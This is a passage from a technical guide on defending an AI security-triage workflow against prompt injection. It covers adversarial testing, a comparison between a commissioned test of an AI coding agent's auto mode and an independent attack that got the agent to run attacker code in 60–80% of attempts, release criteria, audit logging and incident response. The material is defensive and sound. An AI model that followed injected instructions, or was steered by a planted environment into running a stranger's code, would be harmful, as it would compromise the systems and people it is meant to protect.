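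The example company should give its testers the design, the prompts and the policy table, show them the result of each attempt, and allow at least several days for testing. Nasr and colleagues assume that an attacker knows the system and has plenty of computing power, so that a defence doesn't appear strong just because the attacker had limited resources. They also checked their successful attacks by hand in case some had only exploited the scoring software, and the company should do the same before redesigning anything.

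### A commissioned test and an independent one

In August 2026, two tests of Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode gave very different impressions. Auto mode replaces most human approvals with an automated check. For one test, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded.

The scenarios were new to Anthropic, which makes the result more credible. But if the ten attempts at each scenario nearly always end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent trials than to 720, and the upper bound is about 4% instead of 0.4%. The attacks were also tuned against an older model, Opus 4.7. Even without the automated check, they succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test could show very little about what the check added.

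In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, published on 26 August, security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported getting the agent to run an attacker's code in 60–80% of attempts. He wanted to see how the commissioned result would hold up against a targeted attack. He acknowledged that the sample was small. Four successes in five attempts, for example, would be consistent with a true rate from about 28% to over 99%.

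Both results can be accurate. Rehberger built his attack for this particular agent, while the commissioned test measured resistance to a range of attacks developed on another model. The attack and the test also covered different things. Willison (2026) corrected his post on the attack after a reader pointed out that the model never followed a malicious instruction. The attacker had arranged the agent's environment so that an ordinary task had a harmful result. A strict definition of prompt injection would exclude this attack, though the victim would suffer the same harm.

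This is a strong reason to write tests around forbidden outcomes. Testing whether a stranger's code runs covers both attacks, while testing whether the model obeys a hidden instruction covers only one. A buyer can use a commissioned test to compare products on the attacks it includes, but a single successful independent attack is enough to show that the permissions behind the model still matter.

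Willison also mentions a few runs in which the agent noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode refused the command. The example company should check that its own controls don't obstruct recovery. The limit on isolations, for instance, must never prevent an analyst from releasing a laptop.

### Release criteria

The company could require these results before the workflow acts on live items:

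| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reader replaced by code | No forbidden outcome in any of the 7,920 email cases, or in equivalent sets for the other routes |
| Malformed, duplicate, late and edited messages | Every item takes an acceptable route |
| Live model with hostile text | No forbidden outcome in 300 varied tests on each route |
| Testers who adapt | No forbidden outcome in five days of attempts |
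| Harmless controls | At least 90% take the expected route |
| Staff workload | Fewer than 30 items an hour reach the human queue at normal volume |
| Recovery | Staff can stop every automatic action within five minutes and release an isolated computer |

The 90% and five-day figures are judgements, and a company with more staff could accept a lower score on the controls. A release can still pass if the reader is misled, as long as the item reaches an analyst with its evidence intact. Testers should record those cases anyway, because they show how much the company depends on the later checks.

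Once the workflow passes its tests, it should only make proposals for the first few weeks, while analysts decide every case. The company can then turn on labelling, closing and containment one at a time.

Some changes require new tests:

| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model or model version | Which text misleads it, and how it formats answers | Every live-model test, including the adaptive ones |
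| Prompt | The same | Every live-model test |
| Tool or permission | What hostile text can reach | The inventory, permission tests and tests with the reader replaced |
| Log source or parser | Which fields outsiders can write, and where the software cuts them | The inventory and the malformed-input tests |
| Policy table or evidence rule | Which records lead to action | Every combination of record values |

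If a provider hosts the model, the company should request a fixed version. If the provider doesn't offer one, running a few tests every day can reveal an unannounced update. Outside platforms also change, as GitHub's cache did before the Cline incident, so the company should repeat the full set of tests every few months even if it has changed nothing itself.

A fix can also weaken protection that used to work. Anthropic describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode, shared some successful attacks and kept others secret. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the new version caught about half of the secret attacks previously missed, but missed about 2% of those previously caught. The company building the triage workflow should likewise keep some tests from its developers and rerun the old tests after every fix.

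### A record that an intruder can't rewrite

Once the workflow is live, staff need to be able to reconstruct any run. Each run should leave an entry like this:

```
entry = {
    run, time, caller, route,
    input_hash, provenance_labels,
    model_version, prompt_version,
    reader_record, proposal,
    policy_version, policy_result,
    approval, action_taken
}
entry.link = hash(previous_entry.link + entry)
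```

The link makes tampering visible. Someone who alters an old entry also has to recalculate every later link, and if the company copies the latest link to a separate system every few minutes, the recalculated links won't match the copies. To prevent tampering, the workflow's account should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and the workflow's administrators shouldn't control the storage.

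The original item belongs in separate encrypted storage, with only its hash in the entry. The company can then delete an employee's private email at the end of its retention period without breaking the chain.

In its 2026 guidance on AI incidents, Microsoft warns that minimal logging and short retention protect privacy but leave investigators with less evidence. It advises companies to decide how to balance the two before an incident. Triage teams need to keep records long enough to investigate an intrusion that nobody notices for months. If a company deletes original inputs after 30 days, it can't properly review a case closed 60 days ago.

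### Planted alerts and closure rates

The company can measure suppression in the live workflow by planting test alerts. A separate service sends an imitation attack through one of the normal routes at a random time, then checks whether the alert reaches an analyst. If a fault suppresses 10% of such alerts and the service plants 20 a week, the chance of catching the fault within a week is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

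Only that service should know which alerts are tests. Marking the alert text would be simpler, but an attacker who discovered the marker could disguise a real attack as a test. The targets should be a spare computer and a domain the company owns, in case someone contains them. After an analyst decides what to do, the service can reveal that the alert was a test.

Planted alerts are good at exposing a broken log connection, a faulty parser or a drop in model performance. They are less likely to expose new attacks, because the company can plant only attacks it already knows. The random review of closed items helps find them, since it samples from what real attackers have sent.

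Changes in the closure rate can also reveal trouble. Suppose one firewall rule produces 200 alerts a day and the workflow normally closes 120. If the alerts were independent, the standard deviation of daily closures would be √(200 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 7, and an alarm set at three standard deviations would sound above 141 closures or below 99. Real alerts arrive in bursts, so the company should set the limits from its own history. It should compare each day with both the previous week and the weeks just after release, or a slow drift could go unnoticed.

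The company should track the rate for each route and rule separately, along with the rates of failed runs, refusals and approvals. It should also set an alarm for any log source that suddenly stops sending logs. If an intruder gets a single alert closed, none of these rates will change noticeably, so tracking them can't replace the evidence rule for closing alerts.

### If someone may have compromised the workflow

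A suppressed test alert or an unexplained closure may mean an attacker controls part of the workflow. Microsoft recommends putting one named person in charge and containing the damage before investigating the cause. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* adds that staff should be able to carry out at least one containment measure within 60 minutes of declaring an incident.

For the example company, the response would go in this order:

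1. Stop actions. A switch outside the workflow turns off labelling, closing and containment, and pauses current runs. Computers that are already isolated stay isolated until an analyst has reviewed them.
2. Keep intake open. The workflow continues to receive and save every item, marks it "unassessed" and sends it to the human queue. Fixed rules put alerts about protected assets first.
3. Preserve records. Staff copy the audit record, saved notes, caches and the containers of paused runs, which the workflow would normally delete.
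4. Replace credentials. This includes every credential that a run could reach, directly or through shared storage. Staff then try each old one and confirm that the service refuses it, a step that would have exposed Cline's mistake with its npm token.
5. Re-examine earlier closures, starting from the last date on which the company has good reason to think the workflow was sound.

If a stolen credential is still in use, staff should revoke it at once and copy the remaining records afterwards.

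Microsoft's guidance mainly concerns AI products that produce harmful output. Its measures for the first hour include blocking known bad inputs and restricting access, which makes sense for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. In triage, however, the bad input may be the only evidence of an intrusion, and closing the intake would stop the company from seeing further evidence during an attack. An intruder might even trigger a false incident to get the intake closed. The company should restrict what the workflow can do but keep collecting what it receives.

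The guidance also omits the review of earlier closures, which would fit in its second stage, a search for related cases over the next 24 hours. At 2,000 closures a week, a problem that may go back four weeks leaves 8,000 items to review, which would take analysts 267 hours at 30 an hour. Code can first recheck every closure against the original logs, without using the model or its saved notes. If 90% still meet all the closing conditions, analysts have 800 left to review, which would take about 27 hours. They should start with items from the suspected attacker and those that relied on notes from an affected run.

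Microsoft's third stage, fixing the source of the problem, can take days or weeks. Because a model's answers vary, the guidance calls for testing a fix under varied conditions, then monitoring closely until written criteria are met. The company should turn the incident into a new test, repeat the release tests and restore actions one at a time, with automatic closing last.
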